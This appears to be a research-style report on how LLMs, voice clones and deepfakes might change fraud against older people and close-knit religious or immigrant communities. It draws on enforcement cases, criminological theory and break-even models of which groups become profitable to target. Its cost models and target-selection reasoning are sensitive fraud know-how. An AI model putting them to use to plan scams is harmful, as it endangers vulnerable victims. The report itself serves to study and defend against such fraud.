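# AI-Personalized Persuasion in Fraud Against Older People and Close-Knit Communities

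## Affinity fraud, elder fraud and what AI adds

Affinity fraud exploits the trust inside a group, such as a church, an ethnic community or a profession. The fraudster belongs to the group or pretends to. Elder fraud is fraud against older people, whoever commits it, and official US figures usually count victims aged 60 and over. Both existed long before generative AI, but since late 2022 anyone with a phone has had access to software that drafts fluent messages, translates them, keeps up a conversation and sorts through personal data. Police, regulators and banks worry that fraudsters will use it to reach more people in these groups and to persuade a larger share of them to pay. Evidence for one of these effects is often poor evidence for the other.

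### Where the two frauds overlap

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates investment markets and brings civil cases against many affinity frauds. Its *Stopping Affinity Fraud in Your Community* (2023) explains that fraudsters often enlist respected group leaders to promote the scheme, and that many of those leaders are victims too. Many affinity frauds are Ponzi schemes, in which the operator pays earlier investors with later investors' money, so the investment looks sound until new money runs out. In August 2026 the SEC (2026) charged three New Jersey residents over a scheme that raised about $47 million from more than 87 investors, most of them members of Orthodox Jewish communities. The alleged organizer belonged to the same community. According to the complaint, which no court has yet ruled on, he promised to lend the money to small businesses but kept more than $11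 million for himself.

*Jamaican pleads guilty in US$9 million sweepstakes fraud targeting elderly Americans* (Jamaica Gleaner, 2026) describes an elder fraud case in which an international ring took more than $9 million from over 200 elderly Americans in a decade. In a typical sweepstakes scam, the caller announces a prize and then asks for taxes or fees before releasing it. The caller does not need to share a church or a mother tongue with the victim.

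The SEC lists seniors among the groups that affinity fraudsters target, so its use of "affinity fraud" overlaps with elder fraud. The term is more useful when kept for cases where someone exploits group membership. Many cases still count as both, and The Haitian Times reported one in detail.

Margarette Dominique cleaned rooms at a hotel property near Orlando until a vehicle crash in 2019 left her unable to work. Fellow members of her Seventh-day Adventist church came to pray with her, and one of them brought groceries and ran errands. When an insurance settlement arrived, that member told her about an investment that might return as much as $3,000 a month. In October 2021, Dominique went to her bank to get a $22,000 cashier's check. The bank manager asked whether she knew the man she was getting it for. She said yes, "this is a good person, a Christian."

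EminiFX, a Ponzi scheme, drew in at least 25,000 people, most of them Haitian, in eight months. Its founder, a church officer in New York, pleaded guilty and received a nine-year sentence. A judge later ordered him and the company to repay more than $228 million, according to The Christian Post's *Ex-deacon ordered to repay $228M in restitution fleeced from believers*. The claims against the local church members who passed the offer along remain allegations in a civil suit.

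Dominique was in her late fifties when she handed over the check, so a strict count of victims aged 60 and over would leave her out. It would include the 74-year-old retired home health aide who told The Haitian Times that she took $15,100 in cash to a pastor's house. Yet the two women had much the same problem, too little money to live on and no way back to steady work.

To attract investors, the founder of EminiFX claimed that artificial intelligence trading software earned the returns, but people did the persuading, on sickbed visits and weekly Zoom calls.

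### What the software can do

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next, which enables it to write, translate and hold a conversation. ChatGPT and Claude run on LLMs. A voice clone is synthetic speech in a particular person's voice. Software can produce one from a short recording. A deepfake is a synthetic image, video or sound recording that shows a real person saying or doing something they didn't.

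The FBI Internet Crime Complaint Center's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) describes scams that use cloned voices and fake videos. In a grandparent scam, the caller poses as a grandchild in trouble who needs money at once, and a voice clone can supply the grandchild's voice. Fake investment clubs show videos of celebrities, chief executives or other trusted figures endorsing the scheme. Congregations have trusted figures too, and a pastor's sermons on YouTube provide all the audio a scammer needs to clone the pastor's voice.

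AI could change four parts of a fraudster's work. One is **writing**. Phishing messages try to trick people into clicking a link, sharing data or sending money, and spear phishing tailors the message to one recipient. Both need a pretext, a false story that makes the message seem legitimate. Good pretexts used to take time to write. The FBI describes investment scammers who use AI to generate thousands of conversations that look different to each prospective victim. The variety also helps the scammer because a neighbor who has seen one version may not recognize the next.

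**Translation** matters most for immigrant communities. The Department of Justice (2025) lists, among its elder fraud cases, a Peruvian citizen extradited on charges that she managed call centers that defrauded Spanish-speaking consumers, many of them older, for more than five years. That operation needed Spanish-speaking staff. With an LLM, a fraud ring can write to people in languages none of its members know. LLMs write less well in languages with little text online, which probably gives some small communities a little protection, though less each year.

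AI also makes **sustained conversation** cheaper. Some of the costliest scams are slow, such as romance baiting, which builds an intimate online relationship over weeks and then steers the victim into a fake investment. Each victim takes up some of a human operator's working day, but an LLM can carry on many of these conversations at once, at any hour, for very little money per message.

The last is the **choice of targets**. The Federal Reserve, in *Anyone Can be a Victim*, tells banks that criminals combine leaked data with social media to guess a person's emotional state, finances and connections, then tailor their approach, story and request to fit. It also describes bots that test thousands of variations of a scam and track which ones get replies, a method that requires no knowledge of any individual.

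Personalization changes what a message says to fit facts about the person or group who receives it, while microtargeting uses personal data to choose who receives the message, whether or not the wording changes. A fraudster who buys a list of recent widows and mails them all the same letter is microtargeting without personalizing. One who texts every number in an area code, and has software fill in the name of each recipient's nearest church, is personalizing without microtargeting. An LLM makes the second fraudster's job much easier but helps the first less, because the first fraudster's advantage is the list.

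Fraudsters can also reach a narrow audience without specifying one. Social media platforms use ad delivery optimization, which automatically shows ads to the users likely to respond. A scam ad placed with no age setting may still reach mostly retired people if they are the ones who click.

### From contact to loss

What a scam takes in depends on four quantities: how many people the fraudster contacts, how many of those respond, how many of the respondents pay, and how much each payer loses. Written as a product,

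total loss = people contacted × share who respond × share of respondents who pay × average loss per payer.

AI can change any of the four without necessarily changing the others. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Scenario | Contacted | Respond | Pay | Average loss | Total loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 100,000 | 1,000 | 50 | $2,000 | $100,000 |
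| Ten times the messages, same rates | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 500 | $2,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Ten times the messages, most new recipients ignore them | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 100 | $2,000 | $200,000 |
| Same recipients, more convincing message | 100,000 | 2,000 | 60 | $2,000 | $120,000 |

The third scenario is relevant when a security company announces that scam messages have multiplied, because losses may not have grown as much. If the fraudster was already writing to the likeliest victims, the extra 900,000 people are less likely to fall for the scam, so contacting ten times as many people only doubles the losses. Losses may grow even less, because people who receive ten scam texts a week can become more suspicious of all of them.

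In the last scenario, a better message doubles the responses, but most of the additional respondents are just curious and back out when someone asks for money. This possibility is a persistent problem for phishing experiments, which usually report a click rate, the share of recipients who open the link in a test message. A click rate gives some information about the second quantity in the product but no direct information about the third or fourth.

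An LLM could increase losses a good deal by handling replies that a scam operation lacks the staff to pursue. Suppose 1,000 people reply and the staff can work on only 200 of them. If 5% of those 200 pay, the scam has 10 victims. Software that handles all 1,000 replies equally well would raise the number to 50 without the fraudster contacting anyone new. Someone counting only scam messages would miss this increase.

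One type of fraud can draw more complaints than another but cause much smaller losses. In 2025, the FBI received about 48,000 complaints of phishing and spoofing from people aged 60 and over, with losses of $77 million, or roughly $1,600 per complaint. It received some 17,000 complaints of investment fraud from the same age group, with losses of $3.5 billion, or roughly $208,000 per complaint.

Affinity fraud is unusual in that it reaches few people, such as the members of one congregation, but succeeds with a large share of them because the offer comes from someone they already trust. AI adds little for a fraudster who already belongs to the group, but it might help an outsider more. The SEC's definition of affinity fraud has always included people who only pretend to belong. Pretending well used to require the right language, the right religious phrases and some knowledge of who is who,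 and an LLM can supply much of that. Whether it can also help an outsider gain members' trust is an open question, and a message from a stranger who sounds like a member may well do no better than other messages from strangers.

### What "vulnerable" means

Officials and journalists regularly call older people and immigrants vulnerable to fraud. "Vulnerable" can mean any of four things, and each requires different evidence.

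**Greater exposure** means that a person encounters more scams. Membership in a group can be enough to increase it. The EminiFX offer spread through Haitian Adventist churches, so a member heard it repeatedly, while an equally trusting person in another town never heard it.

**Greater susceptibility** means that a person is more likely to respond to a given scam. Most people picture elderly victims this way, but it is the most disputed of the four. Yang, Zhang and Yu (2024) introduce a collection of psychological studies in *Age differences in trust and fraud* and conclude that research has reached no clear consensus. Some studies link cognitive decline and loneliness in old age to fraud. But in one study in the collection, on COVID-19 scams, older adults were no more willing to respond than younger ones and saw the offers as riskier. A group can lose a lot to fraud without being easier to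 fool if it encounters more scams or has more savings.

**Greater harm per loss** means the same sum does more damage to some victims than to others. In July 2026 a woman in Washington State pleaded guilty to defrauding at least 28 people in the Korean community while posing as an investment adviser. Many of her victims were elderly and relying on the money for retirement, according to the Department of Justice's *Federal Way, Washington, woman pleads guilty to fraud scheme*. The SEC (2025) had earlier alleged that she used family relationships and her place in the community to win their trust. A 35-year-old worker who loses $50,000 has three decades to earn it back, which a 75-year-old mostly does not, but a table of dollar losses counts both losses equally.

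**Less access to help** means that a person has fewer chances to hear a warning, report the fraud or recover the money. Both isolation and close community ties can cause this. According to the Federal Reserve, isolated people have few trusted contacts to spot what they missed. According to the SEC, victims in tight-knit groups often try to settle matters among themselves instead of going to the authorities, particularly where a respected leader vouched for the scheme.

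These conditions occur in different combinations. A student who spends all day on social media may see more scams than a grandmother but have only $300 to lose. A retired accountant may be hard to fool but still be ruined by a single scam that succeeds. Dominique probably had three of the four conditions, through her church, her injury and her lack of other income. It is hard to tell from her story whether she was unusually susceptible, because the offer came from a friend and most people believe their friends.

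How much victims ultimately lose also depends on their access to help. After the arrest in the EminiFX case, a court-appointed receiver gathered the remaining money. The Christian Post reports that investors who put in more than $1,000 can expect back 45% of their deposits, minus any earlier withdrawals. Victims who settle privately within the group have no receiver to gather money for them.

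## Criminological and economic theories of target choice

Criminologists and economists have both tried to explain why fraudsters target some people and not others. Criminologists tend to look at the victim's daily life and who else is around, and economists at the time and money each attempt takes. Most of this theory predates LLMs, but it has fairly definite implications for what should change when conversation and translation take much less time and money.

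### Routine activity theory

In 1979 the sociologists Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson tried to explain why crime in the United States had risen after the Second World War even though most people were living better. They traced the rise to changes in daily routine. More women went out to work and more people lived alone, which left more homes empty during the day. Under their routine activity theory, a crime happens when a motivated offender meets a suitable target and no capable guardian is present. A guardian is anyone or anything that might prevent the crime, including a neighbor who happens to be outside. A target's suitability depends on its value, its visibility, how easily the offender can get to it, and its inertia, which for a burglar means how hard it is to carry away.

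Criminologists disagree about how well routine activity theory applies online. As Lam, Lau and colleagues (2026) explain in *The use of IT-safety and coping measures against cybercrimes among older adults*, offender and victim no longer have to be in the same place at the same time, and bystanders rarely deter anyone. Cyber routine activity theory therefore puts more weight on guardians who step in on purpose, such as relatives, banks, platforms and security software. Tests of the theory have given mixed results. In one study that Lam and colleagues cite, visibility affected the risk of several online crimes, including consumer fraud, but the target's value and technical protection made little or no difference. Someone who emails a million addresses doesn't know which recipients have money, which may be why value mattered so little. Software that sorts personal data could make it matter more.

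A hypothetical widower of 78 lives alone in a house he has paid off and has $300,000 in savings. Property records and his wife's obituary make him easy to find, and he is usually home to answer the phone. His money has little inertia because a bank transfer takes minutes. Staying home protects his house from burglars but exposes him to callers, and nobody else is there to ask who is on the line. AI doesn't make him much easier to reach, since offenders could already phone him, but it gives them enough time to call him every day.

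The members of a 150-person congregation that worships in Haitian Creole may each have little money. The church is visible, with names and photographs on its website and services on YouTube, but outsiders who don't speak the language have had trouble approaching its members. The members are also potential guardians for one another, because they talk after the service. Whether they guard against a particular fraud depends on who introduces it. In the EminiFX case, according to the civil suit, church members passed the offer along. An outsider can use an LLM to get past the language barrier, but members may still discuss the offer after church and warn one another.

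Outsiders were trying to defraud close-knit communities before they had much help from AI. *Increased Scam Quality/Quantity (Hypothesis in need of data)?*, a forum post, reproduces a church's warning about emails sent in its pastor's name, some with his photograph from the church website. The post also guesses that small churches are ideal targets for scams written with LLMs, but presents this as a hypothesis in need of data. *Evaluating AI-Enabled deception vulnerability amongst Sub-Saharan-Africa migrants* (2026) suggests that the effort people put into verifying what they receive may help protect language minorities.

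Lam and colleagues applied the online theory to older people in Hong Kong. Between May and August 2023 they ran 23 focus groups with 142 smartphone users aged 55 and over. Participants described callers who posed as a son or daughter or as officials, and others who said "guess who I am" and waited for the victim to supply a name. They also described many guardians, including children who checked suspicious calls and installed antivirus software, friends who compared notes, and television programs that warned about new scams. Some participants taught other older people through a police program. One participant recognized a caller posing as a son as an impostor because the real son speaks Shanghainese at home. Another handed the phone to his wife, who agreed that the voice sounded very much like their son's.

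These findings fit the theory, and the researchers regard them as confirmation, but the study could hardly have contradicted it because it did not compare people who had lost money with people who hadn't, or people with attentive children with people without. Participants also described their coping in front of their peers, which probably made them sound more competent than they are. And since the researchers recruited through elderly centers and a community organization, socially isolated older people are unlikely to be in the sample.

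### Why an implausible opening can pay

Emails that promise a share of a West African fortune have been a joke for decades, and Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research wondered why the senders didn't at least change the country. In one online catalog of such emails, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the money and another 34% named a different West African country, according to Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*

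His explanation starts from the scammer's costs. Sending the email costs almost nothing, but every reply begins a long correspondence, and most people who reply will back out before they pay. Let C be the cost of pursuing someone who never pays, G the net gain from someone who does, and d the share of people who would pay. Pursuing everyone makes money only if

d × G > (1 − d) × C, or equivalently d > C / (G + C).

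If 1% of people would pay, pursuing everyone is profitable only if the gain from each payer is more than 99 times the cost of a failed attempt. When too few people would pay, the scammer can use an absurd story to select likely victims. Anyone who has seen the scam before, looks it up or asks a sensible relative will ignore the email, so the people who reply are more likely to pay. Herley argues that a more believable email would bring in more replies, including more from people who would eventually pay, but earn less overall.

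When potential victims are scarcer, a larger share of them escape. In one of Herley's examples, a successful attempt gains nine times what a failed one costs, and the scammer can tell a likely payer from an unlikely one 90% of the time. If 10% of the population would pay, the most profitable strategy targets 82% of those who would pay. If only 1% would pay, it targets 34% of them, because finding the rest would waste too much effort on people who wouldn't pay. A tenfold drop in potential victims produces about a 24-fold drop in actual victims.

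Herley had no accounts from real scammers, so all of these costs and gains are assumptions. Scammers may also just copy letters that worked for someone else. His explanation could still be right, since a scammer can profit from a filter without understanding it, but the wording of the emails alone isn't enough evidence that filtering is the reason for it.

### When conversation is nearly free

If C is zero, the scammer loses nothing by pursuing people who never pay, and so has no reason to open with an absurd story. In *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*, Schneier and Raghavan (2023) expected LLMs to bring this about, arguing that one scammer could run hundreds or thousands of cons in parallel and that many more people would fall for a subtle, flexible scammer than for the Nigerian story.

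Squire (2026), in *I Do Intend to Deliver*, measured the cost of such conversations. Ten commercially hosted models each played a marketplace seller who offered free patio furniture and asked for a delivery fee of up to $70 in advance. In each conversation, the same model also played the buyer. Buyers paid in 737 of 1,200 conversations. Running both sides of all 1,200 cost $18.12, or about 1.5 cents per conversation.

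Suppose a scam gains $2,000 from each person who pays. If each reply takes $20 of a human operator's time, pursuing every reply breaks even when about one in 100 people who reply pays. If an AI handles each reply for 1.5 cents, one in 130,000 is enough. Defrauding someone of $2,000 takes longer than selling patio furniture, but even at 100 times the cost, or $1.50 per reply, the scam would need only about one in 1,300 to pay.

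When conversations take little human labor, scammers lose most of the labor-saving reason to filter targets. The payment rate in Squire's test is much weaker evidence, because the buyers were models instructed to want the furniture. One type of buyer looked for some sign of a real, findable person before paying, and it paid in only 21% of the conversations in which the seller went along with the scam. Belonging to the same church offers that kind of reassurance.

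An LLM saves a scammer work only if it also handles the replies. Dark Reading, a security news site, has suggested that errors in a scam email may help the scammer by filtering out people who are unlikely to pay. A scammer who uses an LLM to polish the email but still answers replies by hand may therefore end up worse off, because more replies could come from people who would never pay.

Even when conversation takes little effort, scammers still take a risk when they tell a victim where to send money. The destination is often a mule account, a bank account belonging to someone who passes the money on, sometimes without knowing where it came from. If the supposed victim is a decoy run by a bank or a researcher, the scammer can lose the account.

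*The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of this contest in which AI runs both the scammer and the decoys. After each message, the simulated scammer updates its estimate that the other party is a real victim, then continues, probes or gives up. It abandons under 1% of conversations when decoys are 5% of contacts, and about 78% when they are 80%. Its average profit turns negative when decoys are between 55% and 60% of contacts. The researchers chose most of the values behind these thresholds, so the figures aren't forecasts, and reaching the break-even point would take more decoys than real victims. Still, the model gives a plausible reason for a scammer with free labor to keep screening people. The scammer would do this with test questions during the conversation and wouldn't need an unbelievable opening.

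### The smallest group worth attacking

Before writing to a small community, an outsider has to learn its language, its forms of address, who its leaders are and what its members worry about. This costs about the same whether the community has 50 members or 50,000. Attacking a group of N people is profitable on average if

N·p·G > F + N·C,

where p is the chance that a person in the group pays, G is the gain from each payer, F is the cost of learning the group's language and references, and C is now the average cost per person contacted. Solving for N gives N > F / (p·G − C), as long as p·G is greater than C.

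Suppose p is 0.5%, G is $2,000 and C is $1. Each person contacted brings in $10 on average and costs $1, which leaves $9 to pay off F. If learning about the group costs $10,000, for instance because the fraudster has to hire a native speaker, the smallest group worth attacking has about 1,100 people. If an LLM cuts that cost to $200, the minimum is about 23. These inputs are all assumptions, and the result is very sensitive to some of them.

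| Chance of payment (p) | Cost per person (C) | Smallest group if F = $10,000 | Smallest group if F = $200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | $1 | about 1,100 | about 23 |
| 0.1% | $1 | about 10,000 | about 200 |
| 0.05% | $1 | none | none |
| 0.05% | $0.05 | about 10,500 | about 210 |

In the third row, each person brings in $1 on average and costs $1 to contact, so no group is large enough to recover F, the cost of learning its language, however small F is. F matters only when people bring in more on average than they cost to contact.

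Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, apply similar reasoning to software. Breaking into a program with 10,000 users costs less than breaking into one with 10 million, but not a thousand times less, so attackers have mostly ignored small programs, even poorly secured ones. They argue that LLMs could make those programs worth attacking. Similarly, when Herley split one pool of potential victims into 20, each needing its own attack, the share whom the scammer pursued fell from 34% to about 2%. Small language communities may have had this kind of protection, and cheap translation removes part of it. The comparison with software is limited, since an exploit that works on one copy of a program usually works on the others, while a good pretext still fails with most people.

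A published estimate for phishing has the same structure. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) puts the cost of building an automated tool at $16,120, or 260 hours of an engineer's time. With a gain of $136 per victim, it estimates that a fraudster would break even with a group of 2,859 people if 7.9% of clicks led to payment, 10,213 people if 2.35% did, and 54,123 people if 0.6% did. These conversion rates come from legitimate marketing, and the estimate leaves out the time it takes to turn a click into money. But a fraudster has to build the tool only once, so the only fixed cost for the next group is adapting it.

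### Testing the model

A group of 23 people is the smallest that is profitable on average over many attempts. With p at 0.5%, there is an 89% chance that nobody in such a group pays, and the fraudster loses $223. A fraudster who attacked 1,000 groups of this size could expect 115 payers and $230,000, against costs of $223,000. Groups near the minimum size are therefore attractive only to someone who can attack many of them and has no better use for the money. Other fraudsters would start with the largest groups.

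Money laundering may impose a tighter limit. If mules take 30% of each payment, G falls to $1,400 and the smallest group rises only from 23 people to 34. The number of accounts matters more, because a fraudster who can collect only 50 payments a month gains nothing from persuading a 51st person, though he would gain from finding richer victims. If accounts are the main limit, AI may do more to direct scammers toward people with savings, many of them older, than to increase the number of victims.

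**Competition and suspicion** both lower p. An LLM that makes a community cheap for one fraudster to approach makes it cheap for all of them, and a congregation that gets five such messages a month will start to recognize them. If p falls from 0.5% to 0.1%, the smallest group worth attacking grows from 23 people to 200, as the table shows. Close-knit groups may learn especially fast, because one announcement from the pulpit reaches nearly everyone. Heiding and colleagues similarly note that their own profit estimates may hold only until people and companies adapt.

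Trafficked labor could be cheaper than AI, at least for gangs that already control it. Squire notes that UN investigators estimate hundreds of thousands of trafficked people have been forced to run online scams. If holding a worker costs $10 a day and the worker keeps up 30 chats, each chat costs about 33 cents a day, which is more than a short AI conversation. But a gang that already holds the worker saves little by replacing them. It gains from AI mainly when it gets more replies than its workers can answer, or when none of them speak a victim's language.

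The amount stolen per victim may be the most serious problem for the model. The SEC alleged a New Jersey scheme that took in roughly $500,000 per investor. With that much to gain, spending $10,000 to study a community was never an obstacle. Outsiders who stayed away from such communities probably did so because they had little chance of gaining anyone's trust. An insider has an F near zero and a much higher p. LLMs can lower an outsider's F but may not raise p much.

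### What the theories predict

Routine activity theory predicts that the number of scams people encounter depends on how visible and reachable they are, and that age matters mainly because it affects both. Among people who encounter the same number of scams, those with someone to consult should lose money less often. This prediction is less likely to hold for affinity fraud, because the people a victim would consult may be investors themselves.

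If Herley is right, scammers will write more believable openings as they automate their conversations. More people should reply, and although a smaller share of those who reply should pay, the total number of payers should still rise. If scammers who have automated their chats keep sending absurd openings, then either labor costs were never the reason for those openings or scammers are slow to change what works.

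The break-even model predicts that outsiders will begin to target language communities they used to ignore, starting with the larger ones. It does not predict that the average victim in those communities will lose more. If small communities receive many more scam messages but insiders still cause most of the losses, the main barrier for outsiders was gaining trust, and cheaper translation did little to help them gain it.

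## What enforcement records show about affinity fraud

An insider can get a large share of a group to pay because other members do most of the persuading. The best evidence of how this happens comes from regulators, courts and police, who reconstruct schemes after they collapse. Bernard Madoff, a former chairman of the NASDAQ stock exchange, ran one of the best-documented schemes, a Ponzi scheme that collapsed in December 2008. He pleaded guilty to 11 felony counts the following March.

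### How a scheme spreads

Madoff's scheme spread through people whom others in the Jewish community already respected. By the end of the 1970s, four wealthy Jewish entrepreneurs had opened accounts with him, according to The Forward's *The Jewish Roots of Madoff’s Crime*. The first, Stanley Chais, invested his children's trust funds. He also persuaded others to invest in a feeder fund, which pools investors' money and passes it to another manager. For those investors, Chais's word could take the place of checking Madoff's trades, whether or not Chais knew about the fraud.

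Next, the investment appears to pay. Gurun, Stoffman and Yonker (2018) note in *Trust Busting* that, by one estimate, about half of Madoff's clients lost no money. Many of them could therefore have honestly told friends that the investment worked.

WinCapita, a Finnish Ponzi scheme that ran from 2003 to 2008, shows more clearly why these payouts matter. It claimed to profit from horse-race betting and later from currency trading, and it recruited through personal acquaintance rather than shared faith. New members needed an invitation from an existing one, so police files record who invited whom. *How Do Investment Ideas Spread through Social Interaction?* (Rantala, 2016) analyzes those files, which include interviews with more than 3,000 investors. Members had to wait six months before withdrawing money, and the typical new member joined seven months after the person who invited them, so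 most people joined after their inviter had made a profit.

Rantala (2017) found in *Keeping Up with the Ponzis* that inviters were usually slightly older and better off than the people they invited, with a median income gap of 9,450 euros a year. People also invested more when their inviter was older, had more education or had a higher income.

Most members invited nobody or only one or two others, but a few recruited a great many, which made the scheme spread fast. Rantala compared the real network with a simulated one that had the same number of investors and the same average number of invitations, but distributed the invitations more evenly. The idea reached everyone in 15 person-to-person steps in the real network and 161 in the simulated one.

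By this stage, questioning the investment also means questioning a friend's judgment or honesty, so doubt starts to look disloyal. This step is the hardest to document because people don't file complaints about doubts they never voiced, but the WinCapita interviews give some idea of it. In September 2007 a television journalist suggested that the club might be a Ponzi scheme. Many investors later told police that the story had strengthened their faith, because the authorities did nothing and investors assumed they must have checked. Several still refused to believe it was a fraud after the founder had fled the country and taken down the website.

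Finally, victims keep quiet, both because the group is used to settling matters internally and because many of them recruited someone. WinCapita's collapse wrecked relationships between inviters and the people they had brought in, and the police files include references to divorces and suicides. In Madoff's case, silence was only part of the problem. Harry Markopolos, an outside analyst, gave the SEC evidence of the fraud three times, starting in 2000, but the agency acted only after Madoff's son turned him in.

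### What 376 prosecuted schemes had in common

Madoff's fraud was unusually large. *Who Gets Swindled in Ponzi Schemes?* (Deason, Rajgopal and colleagues, 2015) covers 376 Ponzi and pyramid schemes that the SEC prosecuted between 1988 and 2012. The medians were $14.7 million raised, 150 investors, about $87,800 per investor, and a duration of 3.1 years.

The researchers read the SEC's filings and press releases and recorded each type of victim the agency mentioned. Older people came up most often, in 17% of schemes, followed by family and friends (11%), people of the same religion (10%) and people of the same ethnic background (7%). The paper reports that 46% of schemes involved at least one such group, but that looks too high because it equals the sum of the separate categories. About 10% of schemes fell into two or more categories, so the true figure is probably no higher than 36%.

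They then estimated how each feature was related to a scheme's duration and the money it raised, holding the other features constant. The percentages below are calculated from their coefficients.

| Feature of the scheme | Duration | Money raised |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each tie between organizer and victims (family or friends, religion, ethnicity, existing clients) | about 20% longer | no clear difference |
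| Older people among the targets | about 35% longer | no clear difference |
| Marketing through mass media | about 40% shorter | no clear difference |
| Paid recruiters or referral rewards | no clear difference | about 60% more |

Deason and colleagues describe affinity schemes as more successful in general, but these estimates support only the claim that they last longer. The features also explain only around 13% of the variation in duration and under 2% of the variation in money raised. Still, two of the results are relevant to AI. Schemes that advertised to strangers through mass media ended sooner, and the schemes that raised the most money paid people to recruit others.

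Victims of these schemes aren't necessarily poor or badly educated. Hofstetter and Rosas (2025), in *Lessons from a Bubble Burst*, matched government data to nearly 250,000 investors in two Colombian Ponzi schemes that the authorities shut down in 2008. People who were older, more educated or from wealthier households were generally more likely to invest and more likely to profit, though the pattern was uneven. People from the regions where the schemes began also stood out, which fits with recruitment by word of mouth.

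Victims can lose earnings as well as the money they put in. *Household Responses to Phantom Riches* (Knüpfer, Rantala and colleagues, 2023) follows WinCapita investors through administrative records and estimates that they lost 6% of their labor income. Their earnings began to fall when they joined, perhaps because they thought they were rich and worked less, and fell again after the collapse. Over the long run, they lost twice as much in labor income as they had lost in the scheme.

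Gurun and colleagues studied how Madoff's fraud affected people who hadn't invested with him. They identified 10,276 victims from court documents, then compared investment advisers whose clients lived near many victims with advisers whose clients didn't, before and after the fraud came to light. Advisers' assets fell by about 4.9% more where victims per capita were one standard deviation higher. Applied to the whole industry, that amounts to $363 billion in withdrawals, and victims' own losses could explain less than 5% of that total. The effect was concentrated in states that had both many victims and a large Jewish population, and it hadn't reversed four years later.

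The effect remained after the researchers controlled for local economic conditions and matched advisers in similar areas, which matters because the collapse coincided with the financial crisis. The $363 billion estimate is less certain than the existence of the effect, because it assumes that one estimated relationship holds for every adviser in the country. The finding suggests that distrust spreads through the same networks as trust, and counts of contacts, responses and losses do not include this damage.

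### What never reaches the record

All of this evidence comes from schemes that authorities caught. If a congregation finds out that a deacon has taken $60,000 and he quietly repays half, the case never enters the records. SEC cases are also fairly large, and three-quarters of those in the sample raised more than $5 million.

Deason and colleagues found roughly four to five times as many schemes in states with an SEC office as in comparable states without one, though they had expected fewer because a nearby office might deter fraud. The SEC may put offices where the money is, but offices may also detect more of the schemes near them. The timing of cases is similarly hard to interpret. The only quarters with ten or more cases were in 2008 and 2009, probably because frightened investors asked for their money back and the organizers couldn't pay. The SEC's filing date reflects when a scheme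 failed, which may be years after it began to spread.

SEC enforcement records probably make affinity fraud look rarer than it is. Cases that groups settle privately never enter the sample, and Deason and colleagues could record a shared religion only when the SEC mentioned it. Underreporting also complicates their finding that affinity schemes last longer. Members may trust the organizer for longer, as they suggest, or may stop trusting him and tell no one, and either would delay the SEC's filing. Surveys that ask people about fraud they never reported can fill some of this gap.

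The Colombian data avoid one part of the problem because they include people who made money and had no reason to complain, but they cover only schemes that the government shut down.

### Impersonated clergy

Insiders are still behind many of the latest cases. In October 2026 a Washington pastor faced an indictment over an alleged $13 million fraud on church members (McClallen, 2026, *Washington Pastor Indicted in $13 Million Fraud Scheme Targeting Church Members*). The month before, the SEC accused an Illinois man of raising $4.5 million from his own religious community (Romero, 2026, *$4.5M raised on trust alone*). Prosecutors say a former minister near Chicago took at least $2 million over five years from about 40 people, most of them church members, by telling them he was investing it in luxury rehabilitation centers that didn't exist (Moneywise, *Fall from grace*). He signed repayment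 agreements, which may have reassured them. None of these allegations involves using AI to persuade victims.

Outsiders who want the same trust often pretend to be the pastor. A woman in Grimes County, Texas, lost $23,000 after an email in her pastor's name asked her to buy gift cards for church volunteers, according to *Grimes County woman loses $23,000 after scammer impersonates her pastor via email* (Graves, 2026). At a church in Catawba County, North Carolina, scammers asked for two $200 Apple gift cards. One member responded before the church discovered the scam, but nobody lost money, according to *Church members targeted in scam using pastor’s name, gift card request* (WSOC TV, 2026). Impostors had been targeting a Presbyterian church near Detroit for about a year and a half, according to *New imposter scam targeting congregation of metro Detroit church* (Smith, 2026).

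Anyone could write these emails in a minute without AI. The cases show that impostors sometimes get paid, but not whether AI has changed how often this happens.

In cases that do involve AI, the fake material is well documented. Father Mike Schmitz, a priest with a popular podcast, warned in November 2025 about AI-generated videos of himself, some with apocalyptic language, according to Zeale, a Catholic news outlet. The Miami Herald's *The newest church scam* includes a Fort Lauderdale pastor's warning about another deepfake. Security Management's *Troublesome Tithes* lists similar warnings from clergy in Alabama, Florida, Missouri, Nebraska, New York and the Philippines, but gives no figure for money lost.

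Scammers in South Florida reportedly set up hundreds of fake profiles of Father Rafael Capó, a university dean with more than 112,000 Instagram followers (Hoodline, 2026). These profiles show that people are exposed to impersonation, but they are only rough evidence of AI use, because a fake profile needs nothing more than copied photographs. The pastors' warnings are good evidence that the fakes exist and that pastors are worried, but the claim that scammers are using deepfakes to steal from churchgoers on a large scale is still a supposition.

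Anis (2026), in *They look like religious teachers. But they're AI*, describes AI-generated teachers with audiences in the millions. Some people will evidently listen to a religious authority who doesn't exist and whom nobody they know has recommended, though listening is a much smaller step than handing over retirement savings.

### Immigration scams

Losses are much better documented for scams against immigrants. ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, analyzed more than 6,200 complaints about immigration scams that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, received over five years. Complaints averaged about 960 a year from the start of 2021 until the November 2024 election, then reached nearly 2,000 in 2025. Reported losses came to at least $94.4 million.

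Jasmir Urbina, a Nicaraguan asylum-seeker in New Orleans, found a Facebook post advertising the services of Catholic Charities, a large aid organization. It led her to a WhatsApp contact, "Susan Millan," who claimed to have a law degree and chatted about her own sick husband and supportive church. Urbina and her husband paid nearly $10,000. After a five-minute video hearing with a man in a green uniform, "Millan" told Urbina she had won residency and could skip her real court date. Urbina later reported the scam to local and federal authorities. Immigration agents then replaced her virtual check-in with one in person, arrested her there and deported her.

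Much of this is well documented. ProPublica had Urbina's financial records and screenshots, and Catholic Charities confirmed that it had no such attorney. The role of AI is less certain. ProPublica's review of the photograph of "Millan" suggests that it was AI-generated, but nobody has established that software wrote the messages. Chris Ross, a vice president at Catholic Charities who hears from many victims, said he believes scammers are using AI "pretty effectively." The uniforms and staged hearings those victims describe sound more like people in costume than deepfakes.

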